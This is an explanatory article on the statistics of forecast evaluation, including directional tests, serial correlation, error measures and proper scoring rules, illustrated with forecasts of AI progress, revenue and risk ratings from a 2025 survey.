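The staff were right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for always predicting growth and 75% expected by chance. The test statistic S is about 8.1 and the Kuipers score is 0.67. Both indicate more skill than the modest gain in hit rate suggests, because the staff recognised 15 of the 21 quarters without growth, which always predicting growth would have missed.

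Sinclair and colleagues then tested growth and inflation together, because the same economists produce both forecasts and the Federal Reserve uses both to set interest rates. Each combined forecast had four possible answers, such as "growth with rising inflation", and counted as a hit only if both parts were right. Of the 139 forecasts made in the last month of the quarter, 100 (72%) were hits, against 37% expected by chance.

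The evidence was weaker for forecasts made earlier. On inflation alone, forecasts made four or five months before the end of the quarter didn't pass at the 5% level. The joint forecasts passed the 1992 test at every horizon except four months, where the p-value was 8%. At that horizon, the chi-squared and Fisher tests both gave p-values of 1%. Those two tests can detect any relationship between forecasts and outcomes, while the 1992 test counts only exact matches, so the staff's four-month forecasts may have contained some information even though they weren't often completely right.

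These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the forecasts aren't independent. There are only 128 quarters from 1966 to 1997, so some of the 139 forecasts must be for the same quarter, and growth in one quarter tends to resemble growth in the next. This hardly matters for the growth forecasts made in the last month, because S would still be about 4 if the 139 forecasts were worth only about 35 independent ones. The joint result at five months, with a p-value of 2%, might not remain significant after correcting for this dependence.

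### Runs of similar outcomes

Serial correlation, the tendency of successive values to resemble each other, is a common problem with directional tests. If METR's time horizon is above its trend in May, it will probably still be above it in June. Forecasters also tend to keep the same view from one month to the next. A forecaster who happens to expect fast progress at the start of a fast period can therefore be right every month for a year because of one lucky guess.

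Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, found in simulations that the chi-squared, Fisher and Pesaran–Timmermann tests all detect skill too often in serially correlated data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) used simulations to show how large the error can be. They generated forecasts and outcomes that were unrelated, so a test at the 5% level should have found skill 5% of the time.

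| Serial correlation | 20 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.3% | 23.4% | 23.5% | 24.6% |
| 0.8, corrected test | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

When serial correlation was strong, 23.5% of unskilled forecasters passed the test over 100 periods, about the rate expected if only 37 of those periods were independent. Collecting more data didn't reduce this false-alarm rate.

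The corrected test in the last row is Pesaran and Timmermann's extension, published in its final form in 2009. It uses a regression to predict the direction of each outcome from the current forecast and the directions of earlier forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster passes only if the current forecast adds information beyond those earlier directions. Forecasting that progress will stay above trend therefore earns little credit when it is already above trend.

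The correction makes real skill harder to detect. When Pesaran and Timmermann simulated slightly skilled forecasters over 500 periods, the corrected test detected their skill 82% of the time without serial correlation, but only 43% when serial correlation was 0.8. They also tried a simpler correction, which leaves out the earlier directions and only widens the standard error. It still gave false alarms 12% to 13% of the time with 50 or 100 periods.

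The correction can change whether forecasters appear skilled. Pesaran and Timmermann applied both versions of the test to a survey of professional forecasters of the US economy from 1992 to mid-2005. For forecasts of whether growth in the current year would reach 3%, the uncorrected statistic was 4.9, above the 5% significance threshold of about 3.8. The corrected statistic was 2.0, so the apparent skill could easily have been luck. When they divided growth into four narrower ranges, evidence of skill for the current year remained strong after the correction. They found no reliable evidence of skill for the following year with any set of ranges.

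Other researchers have proposed alternatives. Blaskowitz and Herwartz use a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how large the statistic can get by chance. Elsinger, in *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables*, derives a simple adjustment to the chi-squared test. Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, offers a test for small samples that is better than existing tests at detecting skill without raising false alarms. Samples of AI forecasts are usually small, so Bürgi's test may be the most relevant.

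### Questions that share a cause

Forecasts about AI can also depend on each other when they cover the same period, because one new training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks within months. OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores on three of the 2025 survey's benchmarks before the survey had closed.

Suppose a tournament has 40 questions in eight groups of five, and the five outcomes in a group always go the same way. Four groups turn out "faster" and four "slower". A forecaster gives the same answer to all five questions in each group and gets one "faster" group and one "slower" group wrong. That makes 30 hits out of 40 and an S of 3.2, which an unskilled forecaster would reach less than once in a thousand attempts if the 40 outcomes were independent. But the forecaster effectively made only eight predictions. By Fisher's test, someone who guessed at random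 which four groups would be faster would do at least as well 24% of the time.

Real questions are rarely exact copies of each other. When they are partly correlated, the variance of the gap between P and P* grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ryrz, where m is the size of each group, ry is the correlation between outcomes within it and rz is the correlation between forecasts. With groups of five, if both correlations were 0.5, the variance would roughly double, and the 40 questions would be worth about 20 independent ones.

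A shock that affects all 40 questions equally is less of a problem for the test, because it mainly changes the share of "faster" outcomes, which P* already accounts for. But it leaves fewer outcomes on the rarer side, which makes skill harder to detect. A record from a single unusual year is also weak evidence of how the forecaster would do in an ordinary one.

Adding forecasters does not solve the problem. When 400 people answer the same seven questions, there are 2,800 answers but still only seven outcomes.

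### How many questions a test needs

Small differences in hit rate take many questions to detect. The figures below show how many independent questions are needed for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. They are for a balanced set, in which half of the outcomes and half of the forecasts are "faster".

| True hit rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
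| 70% | about 37 |

With 40 independent questions, the test would therefore detect skill in a forecaster as good as A most of the time. It would detect skill in one with a true hit rate of 60% only about a third of the time, so failing the test on 40 questions is weak evidence that a forecaster lacks skill. The AI Digest survey has seven numeric questions a year, so it would take more than 20 years to reach 150, even if all were independent and balanced.

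The test needs many more questions when one outcome is much more common than the other. If nine outcomes in ten are "faster", and a forecaster is right 60% of the time on both kinds, the number needed rises from about 150 to about 420. Most of the extra questions are needed to collect enough "slower" outcomes. Choosing reference values that make the two answers about equally likely keeps the number down.

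Repeated testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If 400 unskilled people take the test at the 5% level, about 20 will pass. Checking one forecaster's record after every new question likewise gives many chances to find a lucky streak. Anatolyev's *Nonparametric retrospection and monitoring of predictability of financial returns* corrects for this repeated checking by giving less weight to the statistic early in the record and raising the one-sided 5% threshold from 1.645 to 1.960.

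### The size of the move

The 1992 test gives the same credit for predicting a small change as a large one and, like the hit rate, ignores how far the forecast was from the outcome. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* illustrates this with two invented sets of 100 forecasts. One set has a mean squared error of 11 and an S of 0.75, so it is close to the outcomes but shows no directional skill. The other has a mean squared error of about 44,558 and an S of 10.05, the highest value possible with 100 forecasts, so every forecast must have had the right direction.

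Forecasters who appear skilled at predicting direction may show little skill when their forecasts must also be close to the outcome. Sitthiyot and Holasut examined three Thai institutions' forecasts of growth and inflation from 2001 to 2021 and found some skill in predicting direction. When they counted a forecast as correct only if it was also within half a percentage point of the outcome, the institutions did little better than informed guesswork.

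Several tests give more weight to large moves. Anatolyev describes one, developed with Gerko, that replaces the direction of each outcome with its size. For share prices, the result measures the profit from buying when the forecast is "up" and selling when it is "down", compared with a benchmark. A forecaster who is right about a few big moves and wrong about many small ones can pass this test and fail the 1992 Pesaran–Timmermann test.

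*Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) introduces a similar test for people who receive only a direction but care about the size of the move. Exchange-rate forecasters did better when the test took size into account. Bürgi's 2025 paper adds a test for cases in which mistakes about extreme events are especially harmful. In that paper, some exchange-rate forecasts were profitable, but they didn't beat a simple statistical model of past rates.

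## Level error and how it relates to direction

Level error is the distance between a point forecast and the outcome. Directional scores ignore this distance but are closely related to it, because absolute error, the simplest measure of distance, is a sum of directional misses.

### Absolute, squared and log error

With f for the forecast and y for the outcome, the usual measures are:

- absolute error: |f − y|
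- squared error: (f − y)²
- log error: |ln f − ln y|, the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome

A log error of 0.69 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 2, either too high or too low. Log error works only for quantities above zero. To score a set of forecasts, scorers average the errors. If the errors are squared, they often take the square root of the average to get back to the original units. The result is called the root mean squared error (RMSE).

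The table applies these measures to two median forecasts from the 2025 AI Digest survey. Its last two rows show the group's error divided by the error of a "no change" forecast.

| | Revenue | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | $4.7 billion | 35% |
| Median forecast | $16 billion | 62% |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion | 82% |
| Absolute error | $14.4 billion | 20 points |
| Squared error | 207 | 400 |
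| Log error | 0.64 (a factor of 1.90) | 0.28 (a factor of 1.32) |
| Absolute error relative to "no change" | 56% | 43% |
| Log error relative to "no change" | 34% | 33% |

The absolute and squared errors are larger for Cybench, but they can't be compared with the revenue errors because the units differ. The revenue error would be 14,400 if revenue were measured in millions of dollars. Log error has no units, and by that measure the revenue forecast was worse. But revenue also moved further from its starting value, and the two log errors are almost the same relative to a forecast of no change.

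Log error is awkward for percentages because it depends on whether successes or failures are counted. A forecast that AI would solve 62% of the Cybench tasks is also a forecast that it would fail 38%. It actually solved 82% and failed 18%, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.3 for successes and 2.1 for failures. Scoring on the logit scale avoids the problem because the logit error is the sum of these two log errors.

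### Which number each error rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes that a company's revenue next year will be $10 billion (a 40% chance), $20 billion (35%) or $60 billion (25%). The median is $20 billion and the mean is $26 billion. The table shows the average error the forecaster should expect from reporting each number. Percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome.

| Reported number | Absolute error | Squared error | Log error | Percentage error |
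|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (mode) | 16 | 660 | 0.69 | 38% |
| $20 billion (median) | 14 | 440 | 0.55 | 57% |
| $26 billion (mean) | 17 | 404 | 0.68 | 89% |

The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by a dollar reduces the error if the outcome is higher and increases it if the outcome is lower, so the best forecast is the one that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Squared error penalises large misses much more heavily, so the best forecast is the mean, which is closer to the unlikely $60 billion.

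Log error also rewards the median. Taking logs changes the distances between outcomes but not their order, so the middle one stays in the middle. Percentage error favours low forecasts, because one that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount.

A well-informed forecaster can look worse than a careless one when the score rewards a different number from the one they report. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked reported the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error (0.96 to 0.97) and easily won on percentage error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. A statistician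 who knew the score in advance and reported the number it rewards beat the optimist and the pessimist on every measure.

Organisers should therefore match the score to the summary statistic they ask for. The survey's group forecasts are medians, so absolute or log error suits them. Squared error would penalise respondents for leaving out the small chance of very high revenue, which raises a mean much more than a median.

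If a forecast that is too low carries four times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, the best number to report is the 80th percentile, not the mean or the median. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) compared this percentile with the mean on 28 forecast dates. The percentile had the lower penalty on all 28, while the mean had the lower squared error on 19.

### Why ratios suit exponential growth

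Suppose a company's revenue grows from $10 billion to $40 billion. One forecaster expected it to double to $20 billion, and another expected it to grow eightfold to $80 billion. Both were wrong by a factor of 2, but their absolute errors were $20 billion and $40 billion. Absolute error therefore penalizes an underestimate less than an overestimate that is wrong by the same factor.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds for exponential growth in general, and that log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. For example, suppose AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months, but a forecaster expects it to double every 7 months.

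| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Outcome | 10.1 hours | 101.6 hours |
| Absolute error | 6.8 hours | 90.8 hours |
| Log error, in doublings | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The forecaster made one mistake about the growth rate. By the second year, the mistake has compounded for twice as long, so the log error doubles, while the absolute error grows 13-fold.

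Log errors also add, which helps explain the revenue miss. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, revenue grew about 4.8-fold from its true level of $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The group's forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth by a factor of 1.40, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.90. If respondents multiplied the figure they were given, as many seem to have done, nearly half of the log error came from the survey rather than from their view of AI.

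The choice of scale can also change which model scores best. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. Taking logs hardly changed the models' ranking on any single forecast, but it changed their average scores considerably. Large errors around epidemic peaks had dominated the averages on the original scale. Taking logs increased the penalty for missing the start of a rise, when the numbers were still small.

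An average of absolute errors on AI revenue would similarly depend mostly on the latest year. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log scores alongside ordinary ones. This seems right for AI too, because the money a company loses by buying too little computing capacity depends on the absolute size of the shortfall, whatever the ratio of forecast to actual demand.

### Absolute error as a sum of misses

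A directional score depends on whether the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of one threshold, the reference value. A scorer could apply the same test at any other threshold and count a miss whenever the two are on opposite sides. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves a general result which implies that adding up these misses over all thresholds gives the absolute error.

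Suppose a quantity was 5 last year and is 7 this year. Forecaster D predicted 4 and forecaster E predicted 11.

| Question | Outcome: 7 | D's forecast: 4 | E's forecast: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4? | Yes | No (miss) | Yes |
| More than 5? | Yes | No (miss) | Yes |
| More than 6? | Yes | No (miss) | Yes |
| More than 7? | No | No | Yes (miss) |
| More than 8? | No | No | Yes (miss) |
| More than 9? | No | No | Yes (miss) |
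| More than 10? | No | No | Yes (miss) |
| Total misses | | 3 | 4 |

Neither forecaster misses at any other whole number. D has three misses and an absolute error of 3, and E has four misses and an absolute error of 4. For quantities that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

|f − y| = ∫ m(θ) dθ

Here m(θ) is 1 if the threshold θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Ehm and colleagues count each miss as half a point, so their total is half the absolute error, but the rankings are the same.

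Scoring direction of change uses only the row "More than 5?", because 5 was last year's value. E was right on that row and D was wrong, so E scores better on direction even though D has the smaller absolute error.

The survey's revenue forecast was wrong for every threshold from $16 billion to $30.4 billion. The starting value of $4.7 billion is outside that range, so the forecast was right on direction. Of the two trend values for 2025, $14 billion is outside the range and $19 billion is inside it, so the result of comparing the forecast with the trend depended on the starting figure.

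Log error is also a sum of misses, but a miss at threshold θ is weighted by 1/θ, so a gap of $1 billion matters more when revenue is low. A directional score puts all the weight on one threshold. With any of these weights, no forecast scores better on average than the median. But under a directional score, every number on the same side of the reference value as the median does equally well, so forecasters have no reason to be careful about the size of the change.

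Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average score at every threshold, in a chart they call a Murphy diagram. A forecaster with fewer misses at every threshold is better on absolute error, log error and direction relative to any fixed value. If the lines cross, as they would for D and E, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter to the person using the forecast. The same method works for probability forecasts, with the cost ratio of a decision as the threshold.

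### Right direction, large error

One forecast in the 2025 survey got the direction right but was much less accurate than a forecast of no change. The group expected public concern about technology to rise to 2%, but it rose to 0.625%, a miss of 1.375 points. Repeating the higher of the survey's two starting values, 0.45%, would have missed by 0.175 points.

Over hundreds of forecasts, getting the direction right more often can also go with larger level errors. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied forecasts by groups of AI models. When the models mostly agreed on direction, their average forecast had the right sign 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when they agreed less. But their errors were 3.19 percentage points larger.

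Most of that difference arose because the outcomes moved further, and so were harder to predict closely, when the models agreed. Compared with a "no change" forecast, the errors were only 0.48 points worse, and the uncertainty range included zero. The advantage on direction disappeared when the researchers took a majority vote on direction instead of the sign of the average. Accuracy was then 53.2% with high agreement and 54.3% with less.

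### Profits and exchange rates

A trader can still make money from a forecast with a large error. The Economics Network gives the extreme example of a series that rises by 0.5 each period. A forecast of −0.5 has an error of 1 and a forecast of +100.5 has an error of 100, but only the second would lead a trader to buy.

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on error measures. They studied forecasts of Treasury-bill rates and found that the size of the errors was only very weakly related to the profits from trading on the forecasts. The correlation between profit and RMSE was not significant and was often positive, with larger errors going with larger profits. Profit was more closely related to directional accuracy.

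Part of this result follows almost directly from how profit is calculated. If a trader buys or sells a fixed amount according to the sign of a forecast, the profit depends on that sign and on how far the market moves, not on the forecast's size. The finding carries over to other decisions only if they also depend on the sign alone. A laboratory choosing how many chips to order, for example, needs the size as well.

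Exchange rates are the best-known case of poor level accuracy. In 1983, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that economic models of exchange rates could not beat a random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay where it is. The models failed even when Meese and Rogoff gave them later economic data that no forecaster could have had at the time. Economists call this the Meese–Rogoff puzzle.

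Meese and Rogoff's result concerns the size of errors, so it doesn't rule out useful forecasts of direction. *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies* (Jordà and Taylor, 2010) cites a 2005 survey of exchange-rate models by Cheung and colleagues, in which the models still had poor RMSE but did rather better against the random walk when forecasting direction. *Heterogeneous expectations and tests of efficiency in the yen/dollar forward exchange rate* (Elliott and Ito, 1998) found that survey forecasts of the yen were not the most accurate by squared error, but that trading on them was profitable on average. The profits were small and varied a lot, so they are modest evidence of useful skill.

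Jordà and Taylor give a simple example of how judging forecasts by squared error, direction or profit can lead to different conclusions. A currency trade returns −2%, −1%, +1% or +2%, all equally likely. One signal predicts the 1% moves exactly, but its predictions of the 2% moves include noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other signal is exact on the 2% moves and noisy on the 1% moves.

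| | Exact on 1% moves | Exact on 2% moves |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Hit rate | 79% | 77% |
| Average profit per trade | 0.66% | 1.04% |

Both signals have a much higher RMSE than the 1.58 that forecasting "no change" every time would give. They still make money because they usually get the direction right. RMSE can't distinguish between them, and the less profitable signal has a slightly higher hit rate, but it is wrong when the most money is at stake.

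### Weighting hits by the size of the move

One remedy is to weight each directional call by how far the outcome moved. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, recommend scores of this kind. The simplest version adds the size of the move for a correct call and subtracts it for a wrong one. For Jordà and Taylor's signals, this score equals the profit, so the more profitable signal scores higher.

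The size-weighted score relates to squared error as a simple miss relates to absolute error. Suppose the penalty for each miss is the distance between the threshold and the outcome. D predicted 4 and the outcome was 7, so D misses over a range of 3 units, with an average penalty of 1.5. The total penalty is 4.5, half of D's squared error of 9. Ehm and colleagues prove that the total is half the squared error for any forecast and outcome. If the scorer keeps only the threshold at the reference value, the penalty is the size of the actual move for a wrong call and zero for a correct one. This ranks forecasters in the same order as the profit.

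Blaskowitz and Herwartz also show that their size-weighted score is less sensitive to outlying forecasts than squared error is. If one respondent had predicted revenue of $500 billion for 2025, the squared error would have been more than 1,000 times that of the group's forecast and could have dominated an average. Both forecasts would have received the same size-weighted score. This is helpful if the $500 billion was a typing error, but not if someone was going to build data centres based on that forecast.

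Weighting by size doesn't solve the problem of questions on which "up" is almost always right. Someone who always says "up" about a rising series still gets full marks, and earns the most points for the largest rises. The reference value has to be a trend or another value that the outcome could fall below. The group's forecast for 2025 revenue would gain about 16 points relative to the lower trend value, one for each billion dollars by which revenue beat it, but would lose about 11 relative to the higher trend value.

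### How little a good hit rate reduces squared error

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, derives a formula that connects the hit rate to squared error:

R² = κ(2p − 1)²

R² is the fraction by which the forecasts reduce average squared error compared with a forecast of "no change", so it is negative if they do worse. The hit rate is p, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the moves vary in size.

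The formula is easiest to follow when every move is one unit up or down, which makes κ equal to 1. Suppose a forecaster is right about direction 60% of the time. The average move in the predicted direction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units, so predicting a full unit would be overconfident. The best forecast under squared error is 0.2 units in that direction. Its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96, compared with 1 for a forecast of no change. R² is therefore 4%, which equals (2 × 0.6 − 1)².

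If the same forecaster predicted full one-unit moves, the hit rate would still be 60%, but the average squared error would be 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, or 60% worse than "no change". Forecasters with directional skill can therefore score worse than "no change" on squared error because they predict moves that are too large.

When moves vary in size, κ is the square of their average size, divided by the average of their squared sizes, after adjusting for predictable changes in volatility. It is about 0.64 if the moves follow a normal distribution and lower if a few moves are extremely large. Zhang estimates κ at 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones.

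| Hit rate | R² with normal moves | R² for the S&P 500 | R² for the Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 64% | 55% | 48% |

If moves are normally distributed, a hit rate of 60% lowers RMSE by only 1.3%. Noise in a short record, or slightly oversized forecasts, could easily hide such a small gain. Zhang notes that hit rates in finance typically range from 55% to 60%, so the small size of the gain may explain part of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle. Even perfect knowledge of direction leaves more than a third of the squared error, because the forecaster still doesn't know how large each move will be.

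The formula applies only when the chance of being right does not depend on the size of the move and the forecasts are the best possible under squared error. The size of each move must also be a predictable level of volatility multiplied by a random shock that is independent of what the forecaster knows. The baseline is a random walk without drift, meaning a series with no tendency to rise or fall.

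Zhang checked the formula with artificial forecasts of the two share indices, using preset hit rates. Forecasts that didn't adjust to changes in volatility often had a negative R² when the hit rate was modest. Forecasts that were larger when they were right did much better than the formula predicts, but Zhang had to use the outcomes to build them. The simulations support the algebra, but they don't show how closely real forecasters follow it.

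The formula can fail badly, as it does for Jordà and Taylor's signals. It would give an R² of 26% to 30% from their hit rates, but the actual R² is −1,900% because the noise makes their predictions far too large.

AI series break the assumptions mainly because they have strong drift. "No change" is such a weak baseline for AI revenue that a mechanical forecast easily beats it. Compared with "no change", tripling the survey's starting figure would have cut the squared error for 2025 by 60%, and the group's forecast cut it by 69%. With the tripled figure as the baseline, the group's R² is 22%. With triple the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion as the baseline, the group's R² is −65%. An R² from one question is only an illustration, but these values differ only because the baseline changed, since the group's forecast and the outcome stayed the same.

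Drift also makes accuracy depend on the size of the move. If a measure usually rises by about 10 and occasionally falls by 1 or 2, someone who always says "up" will be wrong only about the small moves. Steady rises also make the moves more similar in size, which pushes κ above 0.64 and towards 1.

Taking logs and measuring each change against a trend fixed in advance would remove much of the drift. The formula might then roughly indicate how much a given hit rate should reduce squared error. But most AI series cover only a few years, and a single model release can produce a jump much larger than the usual changes, so an estimate of κ from past data could be far off.

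## Probability forecasts and proper scoring rules

A directional call such as "revenue will rise" is the same whether the forecaster is nearly certain or only slightly favors a rise. A probability forecast states how sure the forecaster is, so its score should depend on that too. The scoring rule should also encourage forecasters to report the probabilities they believe, because a badly chosen rule can reward exaggeration.

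### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, write this as an inequality, with lower scores being better:

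E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)]

Here G is the distribution the forecaster believes, F is any distribution they might report, and Y is the outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, the two sides are equal only if F = G.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The expected score of a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p is:

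q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper. To calculate it from probabilities, a scorer counts anything above 50% as a "yes" and anything below as a "no". A forecaster who believes the probability of a "yes" is 70% expects to be wrong 30% of the time if they report anything above 50%, and 70% of the time if they report anything below it. Reporting 70% therefore does as well as any other report, but so does reporting 51% or 99%. Forecasters who care only about hits have no reason to work out which of these probabilities is closest to the truth.

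Some plausible scores, such as the absolute error |p − o|, are not proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but 0.30 if they report 100%. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, and the median of a yes-or-no event is its more likely outcome.

### The log score and confident misses

The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the expected score falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident misses more heavily.

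| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight AI models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 72% to 99%, but the film earned $43.1 million. The Brier score of the most confident forecast was about 1.9 times that of the least confident (0.98 against 0.52), while its log score was about 3.6 times as high (4.61 against 1.27).

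The Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose 95 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gave every event 99.9% and another gave every event 80%. The first has the better Brier score (0.050 to 0.070), but the second has the better log score (0.29 to 0.35), because the first was almost certain about the five events that didn't happen. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have the best expected score under any proper scoring rule. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) shows that the ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on which proper score is used.

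Organisers who use log scores often limit how confident a forecast can be, because no later success can make up for an infinite penalty. Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's stated range, partly to avoid enormous negative scores. Metaculus acknowledges that this spares AI systems the penalty for their worst forecasts.

### The OpenAI risk ratings

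The 2025 AI Digest survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were directional, and people answered them with probabilities. For example, Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* asked whether OpenAI would report a system rated "Medium or higher", at a time when the rating was low. Three of the survey's four questions had a clear outcome.

| Risk area | Median probability | Outcome | Right side of 50%? | Brier score | Log score |
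|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Average | | | 2 of 3 | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The group was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions, but both of its average scores are slightly worse than those from always forecasting 50%. Its two correct forecasts were only mildly confident, so they improved on 50% by 0.09 and 0.13 Brier points. The incorrect one was worse than 50% by 0.24.

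A 10-percentage-point change to one forecast would reverse this result. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), the combined forecast of nine people for the chemical and biological rating was 40%. If the survey's median had also been 40%, instead of 30%, its average Brier score would have been 0.214, comfortably better than always forecasting 50%.

Three questions are too few to show whether the group had skill. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% were the right probabilities and the outcomes were independent, the group would have had about a 40% chance of scoring worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. The real outcomes were also related, because one company assigned all the ratings and a single strong model could raise several of them. Epoch AI calls the group's record on these questions mixed, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

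### The same hits with different confidence

A forecaster can have directional skill and still get a poor Brier score. Forecaster A, invented for the Pesaran–Timmermann example, was right on 28 of 40 questions about whether progress would be faster or slower than its trend. If A had put a 90% probability on every call, the 28 hits would have scored 0.01 each and the 12 misses 0.81 each, for an average of exactly 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. With a probability of 70% on every call, the average would have been 0.21.

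A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973 separates A's skill from A's overconfidence. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe it as follows:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Progress was faster 71% of the time when A forecast "faster" (17 of 24) and 31% of the time when A forecast "slower" (5 of 16). Discrimination measures how far these two frequencies are from the overall rate of 55%. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is 0.55 × 0.45 here.

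| | 90% on every call | 70% on every call |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
| Miscalibration | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| Discrimination | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Uncertainty | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.210 |

For a forecaster like A who uses only two probabilities, discrimination is closely related to the tests of directional skill. A's discrimination divided by uncertainty is 0.15, which equals the chi-squared statistic of 6.1 divided by the number of questions, 40. The directional tests do not measure miscalibration because they use only the calls, not the forecast probabilities.

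AI forecasters are often underconfident. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of about 85% may get a forecast of 60%. That forecast still favours the likelier outcome, but it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.13 to 0.19.

Alur and colleagues correct for hedging with a formula that moves forecasts away from 50%. One simple formula of this kind squares the odds, which turns 60% into 69% and 40% into 31%. No forecast crosses 50%, so the hit rate stays the same, but the Brier score improves if the forecasts were too cautious.

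### Scoring a whole distribution with the CRPS

A forecaster who gives a full distribution for next year's revenue has also given the probability that revenue will exceed any threshold. The 2025 survey's group forecast was only a median of $16 billion, but for illustration we can assume a lognormal distribution around it, in which the natural logarithm of revenue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. There would then be an 80% chance of revenue between $8.4 billion and $30.4 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, at the upper end of that range.

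| Threshold | Forecast chance of exceeding it | Did revenue exceed it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 99% | Yes | 0.00005 |
| $16 billion | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| $20 billion | 33% | Yes | 0.45 |
| $30 billion | 10% | Yes | 0.80 |
| $40 billion | 3% | No | 0.001 |

The same forecast scores nearly perfectly when the threshold is $4.7 billion, the starting value in the survey, and poorly when it is $30 billion. A reader can therefore learn little about a distribution from a single Brier score without knowing which threshold the scorer used.

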